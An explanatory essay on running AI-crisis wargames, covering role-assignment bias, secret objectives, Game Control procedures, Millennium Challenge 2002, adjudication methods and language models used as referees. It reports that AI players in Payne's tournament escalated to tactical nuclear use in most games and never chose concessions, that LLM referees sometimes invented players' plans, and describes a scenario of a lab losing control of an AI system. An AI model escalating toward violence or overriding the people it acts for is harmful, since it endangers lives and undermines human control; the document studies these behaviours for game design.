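The experimenters told some participants before they read the testimony whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. They told others only after they had read everything and written down their estimates. Pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle more often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias behind such failures to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people who know which side they are on give too much weight to the facts that help it.

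The experiment is a reason to take care over the order of events in a wargame, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to predict how much difference the order will make. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when the participants knew their roles before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the new data assigned most of the credibility to a model with no effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success.

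The simplest precaution is to send everyone the public brief before assigning seats. Each player can then write down a few estimates, such as the chance that the laboratory is hiding a serious incident, before Game Control hands out the seats and private briefs. The estimates are also useful in the debrief, because they show how each player read the situation before having a side to defend. In a wargame, unlike in the lawsuit, players also disagree because their private briefs contain different facts, and the early estimates help to separate this cause from the effect of having a side.

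There is also a good argument for assigning seats early. A real president has held office for months or years before a crisis begins and reads every report as president. If the organisers want to see how officials would behave, that bias is part of what they are studying. Late assignment is better for finding out whether a crisis has a solution that all sides could accept, but it leaves players less time to learn an unfamiliar job. Sending the public brief a week before the game and the seat assignments a few days later would mostly meet both needs.

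If players have to learn their seats early, a short exercise may reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same lawsuit between a motorcyclist and a driver. All the students knew their roles before they read the testimony. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of those pairs, 96 per cent settled, compared with 65 per cent of the pairs who made no list. On average, the motorcyclist's guess at the judge's award exceeded the driver's by less than $5,000 with the list and by almost $22,000 without it.

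Earlier attempts that only warned people about the bias had failed, because participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. A private brief could therefore end by asking players to list the weakest points in their seat's position. But a wargame is not meant to produce settlements, and this request could make players more conciliatory than the officials they represent. Organisers who want to compare sessions should include the request in all of them or in none.

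### Does a secret goal write the conflict into the game?

If a designer secretly orders the Chinese team to seize Taiwan's chip factories at any cost, the game may well end in war. A critic would object that such a war shows nothing about China or AI, because the designer wrote it into the brief. Two sets of games with AI players offer some evidence on how much a player's goal can determine the outcome.

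In Payne's tournament, 95 per cent of the games reached the level he counts as tactical nuclear use. A team writing in 2026 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, expected similar escalation when it gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. It tried three set-ups:

| What the team set up | What the AI players did |
|---|---|
| Both countries chose their own agendas | Avoided war, but held nuclear demonstrations |
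| The same, except that Red received new tactical nuclear weapons | Avoided war and held no demonstrations |
| Red received an explicit objective: to resolve the dispute on its own terms | Used nuclear weapons |

The team hypothesized that escalation in such games depends on the objectives, not on the models' dispositions. It ran each set-up only a few times and acknowledged that this could not settle the question. It also named two differences from Payne's games but didn't know which one mattered. Its first two set-ups had no specified goals, and its players could describe any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu.

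The menu could matter a good deal. Ten of its 30 options were nuclear, ranging from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital. But eight options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them during the tournament.

The difference in goals is less clear than it seems, because Payne's rules rewarded aggression even though he never ordered his models to win. He assumed that they would seek the security of the state, and he notes that the code does not make this explicit. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead ended the game. The scenarios also encouraged aggression. In one, whoever held more territory at turn 15 took everything, and in another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A designer can therefore create conflict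 through a game's scoring and scenario, even if no private brief mentions it.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Payne's scenarios were too extreme to extrapolate from. That is fair for the scenarios about a first strike or the fall of a government. But nine of the 21 games had no deadline and concerned an alliance or a shift in the balance of power. Nearly all of those nine also reached the tactical nuclear level.

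Payne's results also suggest that the player matters as well as the game. In the alliance scenario, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. But GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

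None of this tests the effect of secrecy. The War on the Rocks team varied whether Red had an explicit objective, but did not compare a secret objective with a public one. Its players were AI models, and human players may treat an objective as less binding.

The objection is therefore right about some goals. Red could only "resolve the dispute on its terms" at Blue's expense, so the objective left little to negotiate. A goal such as reopening trade across the border before winter would allow several solutions, including some that Blue might welcome. A seat can also have two goals that conflict. The chief executive wants to keep her company independent, but if she also wants to stop whoever has the stolen model, she has a reason to ask the president for help even though doing so could threaten that independence.

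Organisers who want to draw conclusions about the real world should also run the scenario without the secret goal, and again with the same goal in the public brief. If war breaks out whenever the Chinese team has orders to seize the factories, and not otherwise, the organisers have measured the effect of their instruction but not how likely Beijing is to give it.

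## What does Game Control do while the game runs?

After players read their private briefs, Game Control decides what each of them learns and when, mostly through a cycle that repeats every turn. In Avin and colleagues' early role-plays, players negotiated, took private actions, took public actions, and then heard a "world update" from the facilitator. A game had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. A crisis game needs turns that cover hours or days, but the same steps work.

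### One turn, step by step

The second turn of the invented game lasts an hour. Payments have just stopped at three banks, and the chief executive has read her board's letter. Only Game Control knows that the thief used the stolen model against the banks.

*Negotiation* takes the first 20 minutes. The president asks the chief executive why her newest model is offline. She changes the subject and offers to lend engineers to the banks. Game Control knows what she is hiding but does not interrupt. It records who met whom and what they promised, because players will disagree about it two turns later.

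Each seat then writes its *private orders*, stating what it will do in secret, with which resources and for what purpose. For example, the chief executive orders her engineers to rebuild the model at a second site, while the Chinese team orders its intelligence service to find out why she is hiring so many people. Only Game Control sees both orders and knows that the investigation could expose the rebuild. It keeps the exact wording of each order so nobody can later claim that an order included more than it did.

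Players then announce their *public actions*, and Game Control writes down each announcement beside that seat's private orders. For example, the president may announce an inspection of a rival laboratory when Game Control knows that he has picked the wrong company. Because players have already submitted their private orders, they can't respond in secret to an announcement until the next turn.

In *simultaneous resolution*, Game Control lays out all the orders and decides them together, so a team gains nothing by submitting its orders first. Some results depend on others, so Game Control needs a fixed sequence for resolving them. If movements come before searches, for example, the engineers arrive before the Chinese agents look for them. Only Game Control knows why each order succeeded or failed, so it records the ruling, the reason, any die roll and every fact that has changed.

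Game Control next gives each seat a *private report* of what that seat's own people would have noticed, and finally reads everyone a *public update*. The same event can look different in each:

| Who learns it | What they learn about the second site |
|---|---|
| Game Control only | Engineers are rebuilding the model, and Chinese agents have photographed them |
| Chief executive | The rebuilding is on schedule |
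| Chinese government | About 200 people work at night in a data centre that the laboratory had described as closed |
| US president | Nothing, because he sent nobody to look |
| Everyone, in the public update | A local newspaper reports complaints about night-time traffic |

Game Control knows what each report leaves out. It keeps a copy of every report so that it doesn't contradict itself and can show in the debrief who knew what at each point. The public update should contain only what a journalist could have found out by then.

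Some players learn about events mainly from the update. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side in Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American wargame. According to his memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), technicians removed every link to the other side's data from his computer. He followed events through the game's news network and conversations with the ambassador who played his country's leader. Nobody had updated the network's reports in the weeks before play began, so for the first several days the enemy players made decisions without knowing how the rest of the world saw the crisis.

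### The clock, absent actors, questions and stopping

Game Control tracks both real time and time in the story. It might announce that it is six o'clock on Tuesday evening in Washington and that players have ten minutes to submit orders. It also needs a rule for late orders, such as keeping the seat's last instructions in effect, and has to apply it to the president as strictly as to anyone else.

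Game Control speaks for every actor without a seat, such as the banks, Congress and the chief executive's board, which gives it a great deal of influence. On the second day of Millennium Challenge, the leaders of six neighbouring states signed a declaration supporting the American side, and governments in the region opened their bases and airspace to it. Van Riper had seen no diplomacy that could explain the change, and thought the change ruled out any bargaining at a critical time. Game Control could defend such a turn more easily if it had written two lines on each absent actor, saying what the actor wants and what would change its mind.

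Players also ask Game Control about things their characters could know. When the chief executive asks whether the intruder is still in her network, Game Control should consider who on her staff would know and how soon. If her security chief would already have told her, Game Control answers immediately and requires no order. If somebody could find out, getting the answer takes time or an order. The timing of the answer must not reveal the secret. If Game Control says "your engineers need until next round" only when there is an intruder, experienced players will infer from the delay that there is one.

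Finally, Game Control can stop play, and should if a player is distressed, if someone mistakes a game message for a real one, or if it discovers that it accidentally gave a seat a wrong fact. With a good record of each turn, it can resume from the last correct position.

### Pressing a seat without choosing for it

A hidden pressure should change the consequences of a choice but still leave the choice to the player. Before the game, the designer can list what a sensible player might do in response. If there is only one plausible response, the pressure is effectively an order. The board's letter leaves a choice, because the chief executive can go public, resign, persuade two directors to wait a day, or confess to the president and ask him to call the chairman. Game Control has to be ready for each of these responses and have a new job for the player if she resigns.

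Deadlines are the easiest pressure to add and to get wrong. A player usually needs one full turn to hear the demand, talk to others and act. She also needs someone who could extend the deadline. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper's character received an ultimatum with eight provisions to meet by 10 a.m. on 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, without success, had read an American threat to use "all necessary means", and had watched a second group of amphibious ships sail into the Gulf. He concluded that his only option was to strike first. That ultimatum was public, but a secret one can trap a player in the same way.

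A threat to a player's position works better when the player's own conduct triggers it. If the president's party turns on him at a fixed hour, he may feel that Game Control is picking on him. Game Control can avoid this with a written condition, such as that party leaders will demand he dismiss his security adviser if he cannot explain the bank failures by the end of the second turn. The threat should arrive before the last turn, while he still has time to answer it.

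Players need to receive partial intelligence early enough to check it. Game Control should write the reports before play, to keep them consistent with the true state, and release them when a player looks in the right place. The reports should give the president something to investigate, such as a claim that "a source with a mixed record" saw foreign engineers at a data centre, because proof that an attack is under way would leave him little to decide.

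Designers use offers less often than threats, though an offer can divide allies just as well. For example, a Gulf investment fund might offer the chief executive a new data centre if she moves her headquarters abroad. Game Control should make the offer when she is short of something, so a fall in her cash is a good trigger. Accepting should require her to give something up, and she should be able to refuse and stay in the game. If another player could make the offer, Game Control should leave it to that player.

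Pressures fixed in advance make sessions comparable, because every president faces the same problem at the same time. But they can also prevent players' actions from affecting what happens next. Millennium Challenge, for example, had a numbered master list of events. When Van Riper's side asked for an event in which terrorists shot down a civilian aircraft serving the American military, the organisers refused because they could not interrupt the computer run that was processing the deployment. For most AI games, a reasonable compromise is for Game Control to fix each pressure's content and latest time, but introduce it earlier if a written condition is met.

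### A suspected loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a game built largely on partial intelligence. The institute ran it in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium on emerging technologies. After hearing about the institute's research on AI risks, participants took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

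Each development in the sequence changes the meaning of the one before, which gives the players reasons to disagree without anyone having to order them to. If the laboratory has had an accident, the obvious response is to shut the system down and perhaps warn other countries. If a foreign government caused the trouble, that government may learn from a warning that its operation worked. And if China may already have AGI, some officials will want to keep the American system running despite the danger.

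A designer who borrows the scenario should consider having at least one report turn out to be false, because the news only got worse, and players who notice this will believe every alarm. Organisers could also move the opening talk on AI risks to after the game. The talk may have made a loss of control seem more likely, much as the warning about guilty suspects influenced the interrogators in the experiment on staged thefts.

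The institute names government agencies and foreign powers among the roles, but not the laboratory. If no one plays the laboratory, Game Control has to answer for it when players call. Game Control should therefore write down beforehand whether the system has escaped, what the laboratory's staff believe and what they would admit.

The institute concluded that current crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said no plan or manual exists for any of these contingencies. The institute published impressions like these but not the players' decisions, so the exercise is better evidence that officials find the problem hard than of how they would handle it.

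### What neutrality requires

Neutrality means applying the same rules to every seat. Seats can still have unequal information and strength. The president, for example, will always have more spies than the chief executive. A referee can test a ruling by imagining that the opposing team had submitted the same order. The ruling is not neutral if it would change for any reason other than a difference in the teams' resources or information.

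Most refereeing failures are less deliberate than cheating. A referee may accept late orders from entertaining players but not from dull ones. She may reject a surprising move because she has nothing prepared for it, or rescue a seat because the ending she spent weeks writing depends on it. Millennium Challenge is the best-documented example of such a rescue, although its organisers had better reasons than most accounts suggest.

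### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It involved 13,500 service members and combined real troops with computer-simulated ones, as Congress had required. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* states that the purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept of fast warfare set in the near future. Blue, the American side, would use diplomacy, information and economic pressure as well as force, guided by a detailed assessment of the enemy. Red was a rogue commander who held much of a Middle Eastern country.

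Van Riper, who played that commander, already distrusted the organisers. According to an account in War on the Rocks, Game Control told him during the previous year's exercise that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. Game Control had assumed that future sensors would find them. When he complained, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest "free play".

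This time he kept his forces off the radio, sending sensitive messages by courier and signaling aircraft with lights on control towers. Red then launched missiles from land, sea and air, some from commercial ships, and defeated the simulated fleet in ten minutes.

A retired Navy officer with 30 years of experience judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. Game Control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. The organisers then found that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed all hits by those missiles, which took only one cruiser off his list of losses. Van Riper claimed in his memo that Game Control had decided the losses by working backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue.

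Other rulings followed, and the organisers had a reason for most of them:

| What Game Control did | The organisers' reason |
|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting fights at night, while a later version of the rule let Blue start them on land | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| Sent orders to Red's staff from 29 July without going through Van Riper, including orders to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them | Blue was not ready for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events |
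| Refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons | Out of character for the commander, and impossible to fit into the schedule |
| Had Red surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |

Game Control also gave Blue's senior mentor control over the location of Red's chemical weapons, and scripted where Red's commander would be each day until Blue's special forces killed him on schedule. Van Riper thought the changes to the night rules had little effect on the assessment, but that the loss of a "thinking and adaptive" enemy had a very significant one. According to Nextgov (2002), he was so frustrated that he quit midway through.

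General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered Van Riper at a press briefing. The Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), shows that Kernan had recruited Van Riper precisely because he was controversial, and that Kernan thought many of his complaints were valid from Red's point of view. But Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, a contest between two sides, while Kernan called it an experiment, meant to test concepts under conditions that the organisers had to control.

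He also had practical reasons. The transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours. A real commander would have waited for chemical contamination to clear, or landed elsewhere, but the organisers could do neither.

Kernan also disputed what the sinking of the fleet proved. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software copied their positions into the simulation. That put the simulated fleet in view of the shore, when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

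His colleague Major General Dean Cash added that the organisers did learn from the attack. Cash could see both sides' plans and knew it was coming. Blue's commander sensed it, but his staff did not, even though the new assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all". Cash took this as a failure of the concept, which is the kind of result an experiment is meant to find.

Kernan's account of the ships is a good reason not to treat the ten-minute defeat as a forecast of a real battle. Restoring the fleet was also sensible, since thousands of people had more than two weeks of work left. But the distinction between an exercise and an experiment doesn't justify what came later. Organizers can hold Red's moves fixed in an experiment to study how Blue's staff plan and communicate, but they can't then count Blue's victory as evidence that the concept beats an enemy who adapts.

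Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But his own command's final report, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, admits that constraints on Red's free play grew until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured Blue's operational victory. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, teach the event as a model of how not to run a wargame, but their criticism carries less weight than the report's admission because Anderson had served on the Red team.

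Game Control also overrode Blue, forcing its commander into a risky raid to see how fast he could plan one, so it was not simply trying to help Blue win. In both cases it was protecting a planned schedule of events. An AI game booked for four hours can go wrong for the same reason. If the Chinese team cripples the American laboratory in the first turn, Game Control can let the result stand, discuss it for ten minutes, then announce a restart from a stated point and record the two results separately. Pretending that the attack failed would teach the players that planning is useless.

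### When one referee has too much to decide

Suppose a game has eight seats, and each submits two orders and one question per turn. A lone referee with ten minutes to resolve all 24 has 25 seconds for each, including the private reports. She will tend to approve whatever sounds plausible and answer the loudest player first. She may also forget which facts each player is not supposed to know.

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the player running Alphabet did not understand how secret actions worked, so he openly pursued research that an international agreement forbade, and China attacked the company. The game master later thought he should have used dice to decide whether the research could stay secret, but the move had caught him off guard.

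A large staff can be overloaded too. The organisers of Millennium Challenge were short of people, so they restricted night fighting and, for the first two days, stopped Red from obscuring whether its commander was really a rogue. Van Riper also reported that most of Red's terrorist attacks had no measurable effect on Blue because Game Control never ruled on the attacks' results.

The usual remedy is to divide Game Control into several jobs. One person can collect orders and run the clock, another can rule on the orders, and a third can keep the record of the game's true state and check each outgoing report against it. A larger game can add someone to speak for absent actors, someone to write the news, and referees for subjects such as cyberattacks. If Game Control has only two people, the one who makes the rulings should not also keep the record.

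When Game Control divides its work, its parts can lose track of one another. In Millennium Challenge, a special operations cell within Game Control directly gave Blue the information behind its plan for a raid on a terrorist group. The plan appeared to vindicate the new intelligence database, and staff later rebuilt the information trail to match. Most of Blue's propaganda never reached Red's players, although Game Control's staff believed there had been plenty of it. Every fact for a player should therefore pass through the person who keeps the true state, even if that takes an extra minute.

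If delays still build up, the organisers can allow fewer orders per turn or stop the game's clock while the referees catch up. Both are better than rushed rulings, which players cannot tell apart from considered ones.

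## How does Game Control decide whether an action succeeds?

Game Control can decide whether an action succeeds by free judgement, fixed rules, argued cases or dice weighted by judgement. How long a ruling takes depends largely on the method, which also determines how much of the referee's own opinion ends up in the result. Suppose the president launches a cyberattack on the server that holds the stolen model, and he has good intelligence but faces strong defences. This case shows how the methods differ.

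### Four ways to rule on one cyberattack

With *free judgement*, Game Control considers the order and announces what happens. The early role-plays of Avin and colleagues worked this way, though the facilitator sometimes also used a random number generator. In the debrief, players could record any ruling they disagreed with. Free judgement takes seconds and can handle any order a player invents. But if a cyberattack fails, the president can't tell whether the defences were strong or the referee believes that cyberattacks rarely work.

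With *fixed rules*, the designer might decide that the attack succeeds if the attacker's cyber power is at least two points higher than the defender's. Every referee would reach the same result, and players could check it. The referee's beliefs would hardly affect the result, but the designer's would, because the designer chose two points rather than three. The rule also doesn't cover what happens if the president wants to corrupt the stolen copy instead of deleting it.

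An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames usually don't need more precise rulings to be better, even on a physical question such as whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile salvo. The argument is stronger for AI crises, because nobody has records of past ones from which to calculate the odds. A formula that gave an AI a 63.4 per cent chance of escaping would be no more accurate than the guesses its designer put into it.

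With an *argued case*, Game Control settles the attack as in a matrix game, from the players' reasons for and against its success. For example, the chief executive might object that any competent thief keeps a backup. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a version that the matrix-game designer Tom Mouat recommends for high-level policy games. Each participant estimates the attack's chance of success alone, and all reveal their estimates at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median estimate is used, which limits the influence of extreme answers. If five players estimate 10, 50, 60, 60 and 70 per cent, the median is 60 per cent, while the one low estimate pulls the average down to 50.

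Debating an order shows players the reasons for the ruling and draws on more beliefs than the referee's. But it is slow, and at five minutes each, the 16 orders of an eight-seat game would take 80 minutes per turn. Voters also have a stake in the result, and using the median vote gives little protection if three of five want the attack to fail. Players cannot openly debate a secret order, so Game Control has to debate those among its own staff.

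With *weighted dice*, Game Control judges the odds and lets a die decide. If it gives the attack a 60 per cent chance, the attack succeeds on a 9 or higher on a 20-sided die. Listing the possible results before the roll prevents Game Control from choosing a convenient one afterwards:

| Roll | Result of the cyberattack |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | It fails, and the server's owner learns who sent it |
| 5–8 | It fails without a trace |
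| 9–16 | It destroys the server but misses a backup |
| 17–20 | It destroys the server and the backup |

The odds still depend on the referee's judgement, but a die reduces the effect of small differences of opinion. Suppose one referee gives an attack a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 60. On the same roll, they reach different results only if the die shows 9 or 10, which happens one time in ten. Without a die, a referee who thought success slightly more likely than not and one who thought it slightly less likely would disagree every time. Dice also allow unlikely events. Without them, a referee who gives an attack a 20 per cent chance will probably rule it a failure in every session, rather than letting it succeed in about one in five.

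| Method | Speed | What players can check | Whose beliefs matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | Seconds | Nothing, unless the referee explains | The referee's |
| Fixed rules | Fast once the referee knows them | The whole calculation | The designer's |
| Argued cases | Several minutes | The reasons, and the odds if everyone votes | Those of everyone who argues or votes |
| Weighted dice | About a minute | The roll, and the odds if Game Control states them | The referee's, softened by chance |

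Professionals have not settled on one method. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records a Naval War College forum where speakers covered free adjudication and a computer model, and one talk was titled "Leaving the Matrix Behind". A game can also combine methods. Fixed rules suit matters that come up every turn, such as spending and research, and dice suit attacks and other gambles. Argument is worth the time for a few unusual public moves, such as the president offering to open American laboratories to Chinese inspectors.

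The Naval War College's handbook describes semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules set a result and the lead adjudicator can overrule it. Game Control should overrule results rarely and give a reason each time, or players will conclude that the rules apply only when Game Control likes the result.

The referee influences the game whatever method it uses to decide outcomes. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a professional working group on the validity of wargames, calls the adjudicator the "dominant player", according to Epstein. He recommends analysing the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'. This is possible if Game Control includes the main assumption when it records the reason for each ruling. For the cyberattack, "assumes that the thief keeps one backup offline" would be enough. Game Control can also use this note to keep its rulings consistent when the president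 sends agents to look for the backup two turns later.

### What Intelligence Rising's rules assume

Intelligence Rising has fixed rules for research and leaves most policy to the facilitator. Each rule contains an assumption about the world, intended or not. The left column below lists the rules as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them, and the right column lists what they imply.

| Rule | What it assumes |
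|---|---|
| Each team takes two policy actions per turn | Leaders can attend to only a few things, and a company can attend to as many as a superpower |
| Teams allocate research capacity along a technology tree with four levels | Discoveries come in a known order, and more effort brings them sooner |
| Each team has scores for hard, soft and cyber power | A team's power of each kind is the same against every opponent |
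| Each team has a budget | Money limits a team separately from its research capacity |
| Stability starts at 7 on a scale of 10 | One number can add up very different kinds of harm |
| Nationalising a company requires extra checks | Taking over a company is harder than most policies |
| Each party to a treaty may secretly defect | Cheating is a deliberate choice by a team's leaders |
| Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls for its safety | Each system's safety is a separate matter and partly luck |

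The limit on policy actions forces teams to set priorities, but it can also discourage cooperation. If signing a treaty takes one action, a government has only one left that turn for everything else it wants to do, such as regulating its companies or answering a cyberattack. A turn can represent a year or two, and a real government could do all of these at once, although its president could give close attention to only a few.

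In the structured version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of AI talent it assigns to a project. The paper does not give the score needed. If, for example, a die succeeds on a six and one success completes the project, one unit has a 17 per cent chance, three units have 42 per cent and six units have 67 per cent. Doubling the talent from three units to six raises the chance of success by a little more than half. This rule works reasonably well for research in which extra people help less and less, but a field in which ten scientists can do nothing without an eleventh would need another rule.

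The technology tree is based on a stronger assumption. Teams must develop earlier technologies before later ones, ending with radically transformative AI (RTAI), which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or industry did. Because the designers put RTAI in the tree and chose the routes to it, players cannot learn from a session that RTAI is impossible or that it could be reached by a route the designers left out. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the game is based on fairly rapid progress, which they call "in no way certain", and they say so in every debrief.

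The tree doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Some players proposed products that were not on it or founded new organisations, and the facilitator could not rely on a written rule to decide how well those should do.

Scores for power make teams easy to compare but leave out detail. The United States might be very good at breaking into Chinese networks and poor at protecting its own hospitals, but one cyber score has to represent both. If that difference matters to the scenario, the designer can give a team separate scores for attack and defence.

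The stability score has a similar weakness. If a wave of unemployment and a military scare each lower it by one point, they count as equally bad, and a team can make up for one by preventing the other. An early version of the game called the score "world chaos" and used it for many of AI's side effects, including the possibility that hype about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. Game Control can keep the single score, which shows everyone when the world is in trouble, and announce what caused each change so that players respond to the cause.

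### When every party has to behave, and every system has to be safe

The facilitator can use an optional check on treaties, in which each party secretly chooses whether to comply or defect, with no die roll. How easy it is to defect depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. A treaty can be fragile even if each party is fairly reliable, because the chance that all of them comply is lower than the chance that any given one does.

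Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four parties defects with probability 0.2 and that their choices are independent. All four comply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, so:

P(at least one defects) = 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

If four parties to a treaty each have an 80 per cent chance of complying, it is more likely than not that at least one will defect. If Game Control repeats the check at the same odds on each of three turns, the chance of at least one defection rises to 93 per cent.

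Independence is a poor assumption for treaties, because Beijing is more likely to cheat if it believes that Washington is cheating. If the four parties always made the same choice, the chance of any defection would be only 0.2. If no two of them ever defected at the same time, it would be 0.8. To judge a treaty, players therefore need to know how the parties react to one another as well as how reliable each one is. This is a good reason to let players, rather than a die, decide whether a party defects. A die suits cheating that no leader chose, such as a laboratory breaking the treaty without telling its government.

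Dice do decide safety. Each team that deploys RTAI makes its own roll. If each deployment is safe with probability 0.8, again for illustration and assuming independence, then:

P(three deployments are all safe) = 0.8³ = 0.51

| Teams that deploy | All safe, if each is safe with probability 0.8 | All safe, if each is safe with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
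| 3 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Four careful teams, each with a 0.95 chance of deploying a safe system, are together about as likely to avoid an unsafe one as a single careless team with a 0.8 chance. Under this rule, a team that wants a safe world has to consider both its own precautions and how many other teams deploy.

It is also doubtful that each system's safety is independent of the others'. AI laboratories hire one another's researchers and use similar methods, so a flaw in one system may well be present in the rest. If three systems, each with a 0.8 chance of being safe, were always safe or unsafe together, the chance that all are safe would be 0.8 instead of 0.51. But in the remaining fifth of cases all three would be unsafe, leaving no safe system to help contain them. Game Control can represent this by making one roll for all the teams that rely on the same safety method.

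The rule also settles safety with a single roll when a team deploys, but a real system might behave well for a year and then fail after an update or when given a new job. And the roll doesn't determine what an unsafe system does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators resolved safety differently, so the same decision by the players might have ended well in one session and badly in another. Organisers can prevent this by writing down before the game what the odds are, what can change them and what follows a failed roll.

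### Language models as referees

A language model could make rulings faster, since it can turn eight sets of orders into eight private reports during a short break. Several organisations tried models as referees or assistants in 2025 and 2026. Most found them useful, but few tested whether the rulings were good.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies. Players write whatever plans they like. A program acting as Game Control then prompts a language model to combine the plans into a story of what happens over a period such as the next month. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt was enough to make the model supply events that no leader had ordered. In RAND's game, the "Committee on Nature" did this job. When the rulings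 were poor, the model had usually repeated itself from move to move or invented plans that the players had never made.

Hogan and Brennen also ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times with each of three casts of AI players. War broke out in one run when both leaders wanted peace above all, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. This pattern is sensible and suggests that the referee's rulings took the plans into account. But language models wrote both the plans and the outcomes, so the result doesn't show how many of the wars were due to the referee. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw frequencies.

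*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the best-known Snow Globe game, which took place in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could choose an assistant's character, such as a "Pacifist" that preferred the mildest option or a "Tactician" that focused on immediate problems. The game tested these assistants, so its results can't be used to judge how accurate an AI referee would be.

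Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four people answered. "Seemed accurate" is also a weak test, because a fluent model can seem accurate when it is wrong. Some of the assistant's answers broke off early, and others were so long that players lost patience. In an earlier trial with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, players asked for current facts it could not supply, and some became frustrated.

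Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to hallucinate is an advantage in wargames because a referee has to invent outcomes that nobody planned. This is true of the consequences of an action. A referee who rules that a cyberattack missed a backup has invented the backup, and this improves the game. But if the referee reports that the president also bombed the data centre when he gave no such order, the player has lost control of his own seat. Hogan and Brennen had found that inventing players' plans was a common fault in the same system. The usual check of AI-written reports against the true state should therefore cover the players' orders as well.

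The US Army War College used language models for more of the refereeing. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, published by three of its staff in September 2025, describes a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each turn, the teams submitted a map and a plan of five to ten pages. Instructors gave both plans to a language model, along with course material and each team's confidential instructions, and asked it where the plans clashed and what the outcome should be. The instructors decided large battles themselves and had the model estimate the losses. In one report, it calculated that two Chinese brigades landing in southern Taiwan had lost about 70 per cent of their strength.

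The instructors had given the model no criteria, so it used its own. It weighed risk against decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it used allies. According to the article, these criteria generally mirror the curriculum. That could be a problem because the model had been given the course material and may have favored plans that resembled good coursework over plans that would have worked. It sometimes hallucinated, and instructors edited its reports and adjusted outcomes to suit their teaching. The government's own AI tool kept freezing and losing information, so the instructors switched to commercial systems, often using their personal subscriptions. They worried about what the games might reveal about how American officers think.

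The article calls the results universally positive. It does not compare the speed or quality of AI-assisted rulings with that of rulings by instructors working alone. It also does not report any check for whether the model leaked one team's confidential instructions into the other team's report.

*From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports on a wargame experiment in Norway in November 2025. When AI systems ran the entire game without supervision, they told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". When they worked with people, they were good at teaching the rules but weaker at carrying them out. The centre says that rewriting the rules in a structured format significantly improved compliance, but it gives no figures.

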